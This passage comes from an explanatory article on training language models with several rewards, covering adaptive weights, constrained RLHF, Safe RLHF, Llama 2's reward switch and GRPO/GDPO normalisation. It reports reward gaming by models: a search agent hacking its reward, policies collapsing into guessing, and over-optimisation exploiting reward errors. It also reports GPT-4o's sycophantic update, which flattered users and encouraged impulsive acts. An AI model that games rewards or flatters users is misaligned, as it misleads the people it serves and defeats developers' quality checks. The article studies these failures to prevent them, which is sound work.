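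The formula also doesn't account for which goal matters most. It raised the weight on accuracy in the maths experiment because accuracy had the lowest score. If a policy's answers were already accurate but poorly formatted, it would shift weight to format. Developers can build in a preference, but doubling the initial emphasis on accuracy and keeping it throughout training gave an average of 60.2, no better than starting without a preference.

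### A search agent with five rewards

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of many training runs, describes a less controlled case in which a 4-billion-parameter agent answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward had five components. The agent earned points for overlap between its answer and the reference answer (measured by F1) and for grounding the answer in the retrieved text. It lost points for making many tool calls, repeating searches and writing malformed calls.

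At step 500, the agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions was about 26.8%. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score to 88%, but exact-match accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Verma places the turning point at step 1,302, when responses grew long enough to hit the length limit and training collapsed. By these figures, however, accuracy had started falling hundreds of steps earlier. When he doubled the limit, training collapsed again at step 1,416, so he blamed the structure of the reward rather than the limit.

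His remedy was a smoother gate. The agent receives F1 plus the other four components multiplied by $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. This multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so partly correct answers earn some credit for good behaviour. The multiplier also shrinks the penalties, so a completely wrong answer no longer scores lower if the agent also made dozens of pointless searches.

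Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking, but in his other runs, adding rewards without a gate was still better than adding none. Training on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600, with the agent making far too many searches. The ungated sum of all five components lasted longer, although it also declined. The evidence is incomplete, because a run without the grounding reward ran out of memory and a run without the tool-call penalty stopped after about 250 steps. Two evaluations of the same later agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, also gave different averages, 30.8% and 23.1%.

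### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a related failure in a deployed product. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, the update also altered how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

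OpenAI called this an early assessment and said each change may have played a part. It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, nor did it describe the primary reward or the weights. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The account therefore supports the idea that an added reward can weaken the effect of an important one, but it does not establish how much of the damage the new reward caused.

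OpenAI acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The new reward was therefore partly biased towards sycophancy itself, so this is not a clear example of sound rewards combining badly. Williams found a similar bias in a dataset of human preferences. User ratings still looked worth adding because a thumbs-down is useful evidence that something went wrong.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

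## Can limits on each reward keep training in the useful range?

Limits can keep training in the useful range if the developer knows where that range ends, which normally means measuring real quality separately. In constrained training, the developer sets a target for each reward, and that reward's weight rises or falls depending on whether the policy has reached the target. Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights depend instead on how the rewards compare with one another.

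### How the weights adjust

The developer picks one objective to maximise and sets a threshold $b_i$ for each other reward. Let $J_0$ be the policy's average score on the main objective and $J_i$ its average on reward $i$. Training should make $J_0$ as large as possible while keeping each $J_i$ at or above $b_i$. The usual approach combines all of this into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_0(\pi)+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_i(\pi)-b_i\big),\qquad\lambda_i\ge0$$

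Each $\lambda_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and it acts as the weight on reward $i$. Training alternates between two steps. The policy takes a step that raises $L$, just as it would with a weighted sum. Each multiplier then takes a step that lowers $L$:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\eta\,(b_i-J_i)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A reward below its threshold gains weight, and a reward above it loses weight until the weight reaches zero.

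Suppose we want the assistant with the tax question to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average safety score over all prompts at or above 0. Recommending tax evasion scores 3 on helpfulness and −2 on safety, and suggesting a move abroad scores 1 on both. The weight on safety starts at 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.4.

| | Weight on safety | Total for tax evasion | Total for moving abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
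| Start | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| After the first update | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| After the second update | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

If safety averages −0.5 at the start, it misses the threshold by 0.5, so the weight rises by 0.2 and moving abroad becomes the higher-scoring answer. If training then lifts the average to 0.25, the policy is safer than it needs to be, so the weight falls by 0.1 and tax evasion scores higher again.

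A minimum like this doesn't prevent over-optimisation of the safety score. The weight on that score can't go below zero, so nothing pushes the score back down if training on helpfulness happens to raise it. A developer who wants a maximum instead reverses the sign of the constraint. For an exact target, the weight can also go negative, so that training lowers the score when it is above the target.

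### Measuring the proxy points

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used such limits against over-optimisation. They believe theirs was the first study of over-optimisation in rewards made of several parts. They call the value at which a reward stops being useful its "proxy point".

They trained the small model GPT-2 to write the next line of conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, a formula that measures how closely the model's wording matches the line a person wrote, allowing for synonyms. The other reward was 1 if a classifier found that the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

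The researchers averaged six other text metrics instead of using human judgement. Three measured overlap with the human line, and the other three measured the variety and length of the output. They chose these metrics so that pushing either reward too far would lower the average, and didn't intend them to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests how well limits deal with over-optimisation, but provides no evidence about how common over-optimisation is with several rewards.

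When PPO optimised one reward at a time with no KL penalty, the evaluation score, averaged over five random seeds, rose and then fell for both rewards. The researchers then plotted the evaluation score against both rewards at once and fitted a smooth surface to the points. The surface peaked at different reward values from those found in the two separate experiments. The thresholds they used were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, so the ideal policy would match the intent of the human line only about half the time.

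The separate measurements can mislead because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose real quality is $-(a-3)^2-(b-3)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are two rewards, so quality is highest when both are 3. Suppose also that training on either reward alone raises the other half as fast. Training on $a$ alone then gives the best quality at $a=3.6$ and $b=1.8$, because raising $a$ past 3 does some harm but also brings $b$ closer to 3. Training on $b$ alone would likewise give 3.6 for $b$, and a developer who used 3.6 as both thresholds would overshoot on both rewards.

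Moskovitz and colleagues found in their tests that thresholds from the joint surface worked better than thresholds measured separately. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards, but they didn't vary that correlation, and the peak would also move if the benefit of one reward depended on the level of the other.

### Ceilings, floors and exact targets

The researchers compared several ways of using the proxy points:

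| Method | Training maximises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | KL divergence below a set level |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the rewards to their proxy points, with fixed weights | None |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at most its proxy point, and KL divergence below a set level |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original policy | Each reward at least its proxy point |
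| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original policy | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO swap the usual objective and constraint, so that the policy changes as little as possible while reaching the required scores. They had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end of training. μ-PPO's intent score drifted above its proxy point, which may explain why it finished behind. All-PPO kept both rewards below their ceilings but did less well, which the researchers attribute to instability from maximising and limiting the rewards at the same time.

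ξ-PPO's results depended on accurate thresholds. Lowering them by 10% made the policy improve faster at first but level off at a lower evaluation score. Raising them by 10% let the policy keep optimising the rewards past the point where they were useful, and real quality fell.

They also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long as planned, with three seeds instead of five. ξ-PPO's evaluation score held up better than PPO's. Fixed weights suit a particular length of training, because the policy keeps changing for as long as the weighted sum can rise. ξ-PPO stops pushing each reward up once that reward reaches its target.

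The comparison with PPO looks fair, because the researchers tuned PPO's weights over ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. But it doesn't show that constraints make better policies possible. The formula behind DPO gives the ideal policy for any fixed set of weights and a KL penalty, and the ideal constrained policy has the same form, with the final multipliers as its weights. In principle, a developer who knew those weights could use them from the start. The advantage of constrained training is that it finds suitable weights and changes them as the policy changes.

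This evidence comes from one small model and two rewards, neither of them learned from human comparisons, so it is a narrow basis for conclusions about modern RLHF. The method also works with learned rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies it to a single language-model reward and uses a gold model to locate the proxy point.

Finding a proxy point requires the true measure of quality or a good substitute, and this limitation is harder to remove. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search algorithm that adjusts the thresholds within one run. It avoids some of the preliminary runs but still needs repeated evaluations on the true measure. A developer who can run those evaluations could also stop an ordinary run at its peak. Limits are more useful when the rewards peak at different times, because stopping early halts progress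 on all of them.

### Safe RLHF's limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a constraint to make a 7-billion-parameter assistant helpful without making it harmful. Labellers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness data to train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

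An ordinary Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero, so a threshold on it would be arbitrary. The cost model's training loss therefore has a second part:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $y_w$ is the more harmful of the two answers, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term trains the model to rank answers. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so that zero separates the two.

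Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. A limit on the average still allows serious failures. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. The researchers tightened the limit to −3 after the first of their three rounds of training.

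Human evaluators preferred the final model to the original. Its Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. The share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

These gains came from the whole programme and not from the constraint alone. Each round also brought new comparisons and retrained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Two narrower tests used first-round data, with GPT-4 as the judge:

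- **Fixed weights.** The researchers trained policies on helpfulness minus a fixed multiple of the cost, with seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high multiples improved one goal at the expense of the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did less well than Safe RLHF.
- **A single preference.** Labellers gave one overall preference for each pair of first-round answers, and the researchers trained a policy on that. It became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Labellers also agreed with one another less often, 61.65% of the time compared with 69.00% for helpfulness alone and 66.53% for safety alone.

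Safe RLHF's results therefore seem to depend partly on the separate labels as well as on the moving weight. The experiments don't show that the method prevents over-optimisation, because the researchers didn't track a gold reward during training. The method also doesn't cap the helpfulness score, so only the KL penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in that score.

The method did less well when Li, Zhang and colleagues ran it on Mistral-7B as a baseline for their gradient-combining method. Helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but harmlessness barely changed, from 1.78 to 1.83, and the share of harmless responses fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. A constraint affects training only while the policy violates it, and this model's average may already have been within the limit. If so, the limit allowed nearly a third of the responses to be harmful. The researchers may also have tuned the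 baseline less carefully than their own method.

Several later methods replace the limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta used a simpler rule, without multipliers, for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each with scores between 0 and 1, because a single model may not judge both well. The safety model predicted 64.5% of human choices in Meta's safety comparisons but 56.2% in its helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness model was more balanced, at 62.8% for safety and 63.2% for helpfulness.

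For each response, training used only one of the two scores. It used the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. The developers then rescaled the chosen scores to keep training stable and to balance them against the KL penalty.

Unlike Safe RLHF's limit, this threshold applies to each response separately, so a very safe answer can't compensate for a dangerous one. In Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The tags on prompts are a backup for the rest.

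The rule can also lead training to favour a harmful answer over a harmless one. If nobody has tagged the tax question, advice to evade tax with a safety score of 0.10 gets a reward of 0.10, while a harmless but useless suggestion with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05. On tagged prompts, helpfulness adds nothing directly to the reward, so a refusal could score as well as a safe and useful answer.

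The developers also limited over-optimisation by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed, training with PPO for only 200 to 400 iterations, and using held-out prompts to decide when to stop. We therefore can't tell from the finished models' good results how much the switching rule contributed.

### Why the weights oscillate

A rule like Llama 2's is fixed, but a multiplier and a policy keep reacting to each other. The weight on a reward rises as long as the reward is below its threshold, so by the time the policy reaches the threshold, the weight is often too high. The policy overshoots, the weight falls, and the cycle repeats, as in the tax example.

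The simplest version has a policy that picks a number $x$ to maximise $xy$, while a multiplier picks $y$ to minimise it. The solution is $x=y=0$. With step size $\alpha$, the updates are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\alpha x_t$$

and squaring and adding them gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\alpha^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

Each step therefore moves the pair slightly further from the solution, and the path spirals outward. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a start at $x=1$ and $y=0$, one full turn takes about 63 steps. The last point of that turn is 1.37 from the solution, but the average of all the points is only 0.06 away, because points on opposite sides cancel out.

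That is roughly why the basic method's guarantee covers only averages, and only if training can choose any probability distribution over responses. A guarantee about averages is of little practical use because developers normally release the last version from training. To get the policy that the theory promises, they would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each response.

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method and made two changes to reduce the swings. They kept each multiplier between 0 and 1 for minimums and between −1 and 1 for exact targets. They also removed most of the momentum from its updates, because momentum kept the weight high after the policy had reached the threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of one that changes during training.

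*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proves a convergence guarantee for the last version of the policy. The method updates the policy and the multipliers, each using a prediction of how the other will change. In practice, it replaces the latest gradient for the multiplier, $g_t$, with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. If the policy missed its threshold by 0.5 last time and by 0.3 this time, the method updates the multiplier as though the miss were 0.1. This makes the multiplier stop rising before the policy overshoots the threshold.

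Their proof applies when training can choose any distribution over responses. It shows that the distance from the best policy and the correct multipliers has an upper bound that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy can exceed every threshold by a margin, and that the starting policy gives every response at least some minimum probability.

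The last two assumptions matter in practice. If no policy can meet all the thresholds, the multipliers may keep growing. The theorem also doesn't cover ξ-PPO, the variant that did best in the GPT-2 experiments, because it uses exact targets, which leave no room to spare. The minimum probability is tiny for a language model because there are so many possible responses. Good responses can become too rare to recover in practice, as happened when the Lagrangian run with a brevity reward collapsed into guessing.

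For a real network with a limited number of parameters, the policy is only guaranteed to get close to the best one. The remaining gap depends on errors in the updates and on that minimum probability.

Li, Ju and Shroff illustrate the method with a policy that has two possible responses and must give one of them at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, the basic method kept oscillating while theirs converged. The basic method would probably have converged too with smaller steps. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that it converges when both step sizes are below about 0.24, because the KL penalty then damps the oscillation faster than the updates amplify it.

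They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model that Safe RLHF started from, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. Their method met the safety limit, while the basic one ended with worse safety scores. But they deliberately chose step sizes that would make the basic method unstable, with learning rates about five times those in Safe RLHF for the policy and 12 to 50 times for the multiplier. They also scored the finished policies with the same reward and cost models used in training, so the test is evidence that training was more stable but not that the answers were better.

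## Does training on several rewards make runs less stable?

Training on several rewards probably does make runs less stable, though researchers have seldom compared it directly with training on one. In constrained training, the reward weights can oscillate, a problem that a single reward doesn't have. The way GRPO turns a sum of rewards into advantages causes other problems, which developers can partly fix. Training on a single reward isn't reliably stable either.

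### Why runs with one reward fail

PPO is sensitive to the scale of the reward. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten and changes nothing else, the KL penalty becomes a tenth as strong relative to the reward, and the value network has to predict numbers ten times as large. Developers therefore usually rescale the rewards or the advantages to a standard size. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives an example with small PPO agents, rather than language models, on a task that rarely gave a reward. The agents solved the task on 11 of 20 random seeds when the training code normalised the advantages in each minibatch, and on none without normalisation.

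PPO also depends on its value network, which has to predict the rewards of a policy that keeps changing. If the responses to a prompt score 3 on average but the value network predicts 2, a below-average response that scores 2.5 gets an advantage of +0.5, and the update makes it more likely. Such errors make each update noisier, though they largely cancel out over many samples because better responses get larger advantages. InstructGPT's value network started as a copy of the reward model so that its early predictions would be reasonable.

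Drift from the starting model makes these problems worse, because the reward model and the value network must score responses unlike those they were trained on. The usual remedies are the KL penalty, PPO's limit on the size of each update, and early stopping.

GRPO needs no value network, but it learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward, because every advantage is zero. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) notes that one such group doesn't mean training has collapsed, since the responses may all be correct and other prompts can still provide a signal. Training collapses this way only if poor responses become so common that the signal doesn't return. Some developers discard groups with identical rewards and sample other prompts.

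Nearly identical rewards can do more damage. If two responses score 0.400 and 0.401, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if they had scored 0 and 1. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), on training models to write fast code for AMD graphics chips, reports that training collapsed because dividing by a small standard deviation magnified trivial differences, and that the collapses ended once this division was removed.

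### What counts as unstable

Researchers look for three signs of instability: results that vary widely between random seeds, collapse late in training, and failure to learn one of the objectives.

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) define collapse for models trained to reason briefly. The average length of the reasoning must fall below a threshold, such as 500 tokens, and accuracy must stay at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO for 1,200 steps. Correct answers earned a bonus for brevity, and in some runs the length of wrong answers also affected the reward, with a weight of 0.01 to 0.10.

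| Training | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, one seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, another seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| Same bonus, weight of 0.01 on wrong answers | 65.8% | 901 |
| Same bonus, weight of 0.05 on wrong answers | 61.8% | 991 |
| Same bonus, weight of 0.10 on wrong answers | 66.2% | 1,453 |

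The bonus for short answers is gated, meaning the model receives it only when the answer is correct. Gating protected accuracy best in the experiments with a hard and an easy reward, but it doesn't guarantee stability. Here, training with the same recipe was stable with one seed and collapsed with another.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a length signal on wrong answers makes collapse close to inevitable. These runs alone can't establish that, because even if every recipe had a 50% chance of collapsing, all three runs would collapse one time in eight. However, the other reward designs they tried fit the same pattern.

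When every answer in a group is wrong, the problem is that a length difference of a few tokens gets as large an update as the difference between right and wrong. They argue instead that tiny length differences produce advantages that grow without limit, but in their own example of two wrong answers, each advantage has a size of exactly 1, however close the lengths are. Their explanation also assumes that shorter wrong answers get a higher reward than longer ones, while the formula they print for these runs gives the longer ones a slightly higher reward.

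They also argue that a pass-or-fail length limit avoids this problem, because a response gains nothing by becoming shorter once it is within the limit. That can't hold for every limit, since Li, Woo and colleagues used a pass-or-fail limit of 200 tokens and got policies that guessed. A limit may be safe only if it leaves the model enough tokens for its reasoning.

### One objective against three

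Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison between one reward and several in *EMORL*. They trained T5-base, a small model with 220 million parameters, to write a counsellor's reply to a client. Separate models scored each reply from 0 to 1 for reflection (how well it captures what the client said), empathy and fluency. The training algorithm compared each reply's reward with the average reward of several candidate replies, much as GRPO does.

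Three sets of runs optimised one score each. A fourth used the equally weighted average of all three scores, and a fifth used DynaOpt, which adjusts the weights during training. Each set had five random seeds, and each run stopped when it converged. The table gives the mean and the spread.

| Training reward | Final reward | Training examples used | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection only | 0.997 ± 0.003 | 13,209 ± 335 | 4,175 ± 104 |
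| Empathy only | 0.994 ± 0.004 | 7,136 ± 474 | 2,232 ± 83 |
| Fluency only | 0.880 ± 0.000 | 4,809 ± 178 | 1,629 ± 58 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.849 ± 0.017 | 23,398 ± 7,390 | 5,968 ± 1,876 |
| All three, adaptive weights | 0.832 ± 0.008 | 31,328 ± 16,736 | 8,029 ± 4,366 |

Training on three scores made the length of a run much harder to predict than training on one. The number of examples needed varied by 3% to 7% of the mean in the single-objective runs, compared with 32% in the three-score runs with equal weights and 53% in those with adaptive weights. The final reward hardly varied in any of them. Part of the spread in run length may come from the stopping rule, because a reward that rises slowly and unevenly can trigger an early stop in one run and not in another.

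The rewards aren't comparable, because Kong and colleagues scored each single-objective policy only on its own objective. The table doesn't show, for example, whether the fluent policy was empathetic. Single-objective policies can do very badly on other objectives, as the helpful but very harmful Mistral-7B policy did. A fairer comparison would count all three single-objective runs together, since a developer would need all three to cover the objectives. They used about 25,200 examples and took about 8,000 seconds in total, slightly more data and roughly a third more time than one run with equal weights.

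A steady final reward also did not mean good replies. After training with equal weights, the automatic fluency score rose from 0.48 to 0.75 on one test set and from 0.64 to 0.79 on the other. But two mental health experts rated the fluency of the same model's replies at 0.69 before training and 0.44 after it. One of the trained model's replies to an injured client included the sentence "You know you want to take your injury further."

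This is one study of a small model, with short replies and automatic scores. It is reasonable evidence that combining objectives can make training slower and less predictable, but the effect may be much larger or smaller in a large model.

### How GRPO loses information

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trace some of the instability to GRPO's normalisation. GRPO adds up the rewards for each response and then normalises the totals across the group of responses to a prompt, whereas their method, GDPO, normalises each reward across the group before adding the results.

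| Totals of the two responses | Rewards that differ | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | One | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | Both | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −1.4142 and 1.4142 |
| 1 and 2 | One | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |

When GRPO compares two responses, one that scores higher than the other on both rewards gets the same advantage as it would for scoring higher on only one. Under GDPO, it gets twice the advantage for scoring higher on both.

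GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction. If two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, each response's normalised scores for the two rewards are equal and opposite. They cancel, so every advantage is still zero, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would help in this case.

The method does help when the rewards overlap less neatly. Take four responses, one correct but badly formatted, two well formatted but wrong, and one that is neither:

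| Response | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wrong, well formatted (two responses) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO favours the correct response because correctness is rarer here than good format. In general, if a share $p$ of the group earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, normalising that reward on its own sets the gap between success and failure to

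$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

With the standard deviation that divides by the group size, the gap is 2 when half the responses succeed and about 4.1 when either one in sixteen or fifteen in sixteen succeed. Extra weight on a rare success is useful, but GDPO gives the same extra weight to a reward that the policy already earns almost every time.

After adding the normalised scores, GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, some runs failed to converge.

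### GDPO in practice

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with one reward for making the right calls and another for using the required format. They repeated each recipe five times and tested the finished models on a public benchmark. The table shows average results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
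| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO did best on both accuracy and format, though the number of steps it took to learn the format varied more between runs than with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its advantage was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

The 0% result means the model completely failed to learn one objective. The reward for correct calls ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format contributes little to the raw total. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group whose responses differ only in format still produces full-sized advantages. Without the division, the advantages in such a group stay small. This probably explains the failure, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

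The same change that ruined format here stopped the collapses in *AMDKernelVault*. The difference may lie in how the rewards depend on each other. That project gave 0.4 points for code that compiled and 1.0 for correct code. Code has to compile before it can be correct, so the policy couldn't earn the larger reward without meeting the requirement for the smaller one. But a policy calling tools could apparently make correct calls without meeting the format requirement. Whether to divide by the standard deviation therefore depends on the set of rewards.

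Liu and colleagues used GRPO and GDPO to train on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping responses within 4,000 tokens. With both methods, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO. Under GRPO, it recovered less and began to decline after about 400 steps, while the longest responses in each batch grew longer again.

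The finished models' scores on AIME, the hardest set of problems, show how much the length reward reduced accuracy. The figures in brackets are the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

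Both methods left all three models less accurate on these problems than before training. Models trained with GDPO lost less accuracy than those trained with GRPO and kept more responses within the limit. Results on the easier sets were closer, and often slightly above the untrained model's.

When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. GRPO can cancel a small weight when it divides by the standard deviation, but GDPO applies the weights after that division, so cancellation can't fully explain the small effect. The length reward was also much easier to earn, and even a modest weight seems to have been enough for the policy to learn it first.

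Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked much better, at least with GDPO. On AIME, accuracy rose to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of responses were too long. GRPO with the same condition reached 53.3%, with 29.2% too long. Changing the weights also had a more predictable effect, as lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long responses. This suggests that the condition and GDPO's normalisation fix different problems and work best together.

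The last experiment, on programming tasks, added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's average pass rate across four test sets was 63.4%, compared with 60.9% for GRPO. With three, both averaged about 62%, although GDPO's programs had fewer errors and were less often too long.

### Later tests and corrections

Other groups have found smaller benefits from separate normalisation. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of programming model on seven rewards. Average pass rates under GRPO and GDPO differed by at most 0.2 points for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling task and tested on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO was 1.3 points more accurate than GRPO for the smaller model and 0.7 points less accurate for the larger one.

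Much of the later work changes what GRPO or GDPO divides by, or how the weights move. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which came out before GDPO, weights each reward according to its variance so that all of them contribute evenly. Hu and colleagues deal with rewards that are correlated or on very different scales. The variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of rewards:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)=\sum_i\sum_j\sigma_i\sigma_j\rho_{ij}$$

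$\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between rewards $i$ and $j$. In an example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total variance, so it largely determines how much GRPO shrinks the advantages for the whole group. The proposed method uses only the correlations in the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. It therefore changes how strongly the policy learns from each group, but not the ranking of responses within it. A group whose rewards differ only slightly usually gets a very small update, much as it does without any division. The method achieved the highest average pass rate at every model size, with gains over GRPO of 0.8 to 4.2 points.

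He and colleagues address the extra weight that GDPO gives to a reward the policy has nearly mastered. In their example, random fluctuations of 0.05 in such a reward become normalised scores of about 1.4, almost as large as the 1.7 from a reward the policy is still learning. Their method, SAW, sets each weight in proportion to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, so the weight falls as the reward becomes high and uniform. SAW raised average accuracy on tool calling by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

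Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure saturation more directly. If a reward's batch average has covered a fraction $s$ of the distance from its minimum to its maximum, they multiply its weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.75$, a format reward averaging 0.9 out of 1 gets a multiplier of 0.18, and a correctness reward averaging 0.3 gets 0.77. The rule assumes that the policy can reach the maximum. If the policy cannot raise a reward further and its average is still low, the reward keeps a high weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the maximum may overstate the room for improvement.

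SA-MRPO was compared with several other methods, including DVAO and GD²PO, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for correctness and short responses. DVAO sets each reward's weight according to its variance, and GD²PO reduces conflicts between the rewards' separate advantages. Each result for a trained model is an average over two or three seeds on four sets of maths problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Spread across seeds | Mean tokens |
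|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | – | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 0.7 | 834 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 0.8 | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 2.2 | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 2.1 | 856 |

Only SA-MRPO beat the untrained model, and its lead of 2.1 points is no bigger than its spread. On AIME alone, its accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 28.3%. All the methods made responses much shorter, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected. GRPO had both the lowest accuracy and the smallest spread, so a developer needs to look at the average as well as the spread.

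Separate normalisation also didn't prevent the collapse into guessing when Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded very short answers. Liu and colleagues saw only a temporary fall in correctness with GDPO, perhaps because their limit of 4,000 tokens left much more room for reasoning than a limit of 200.

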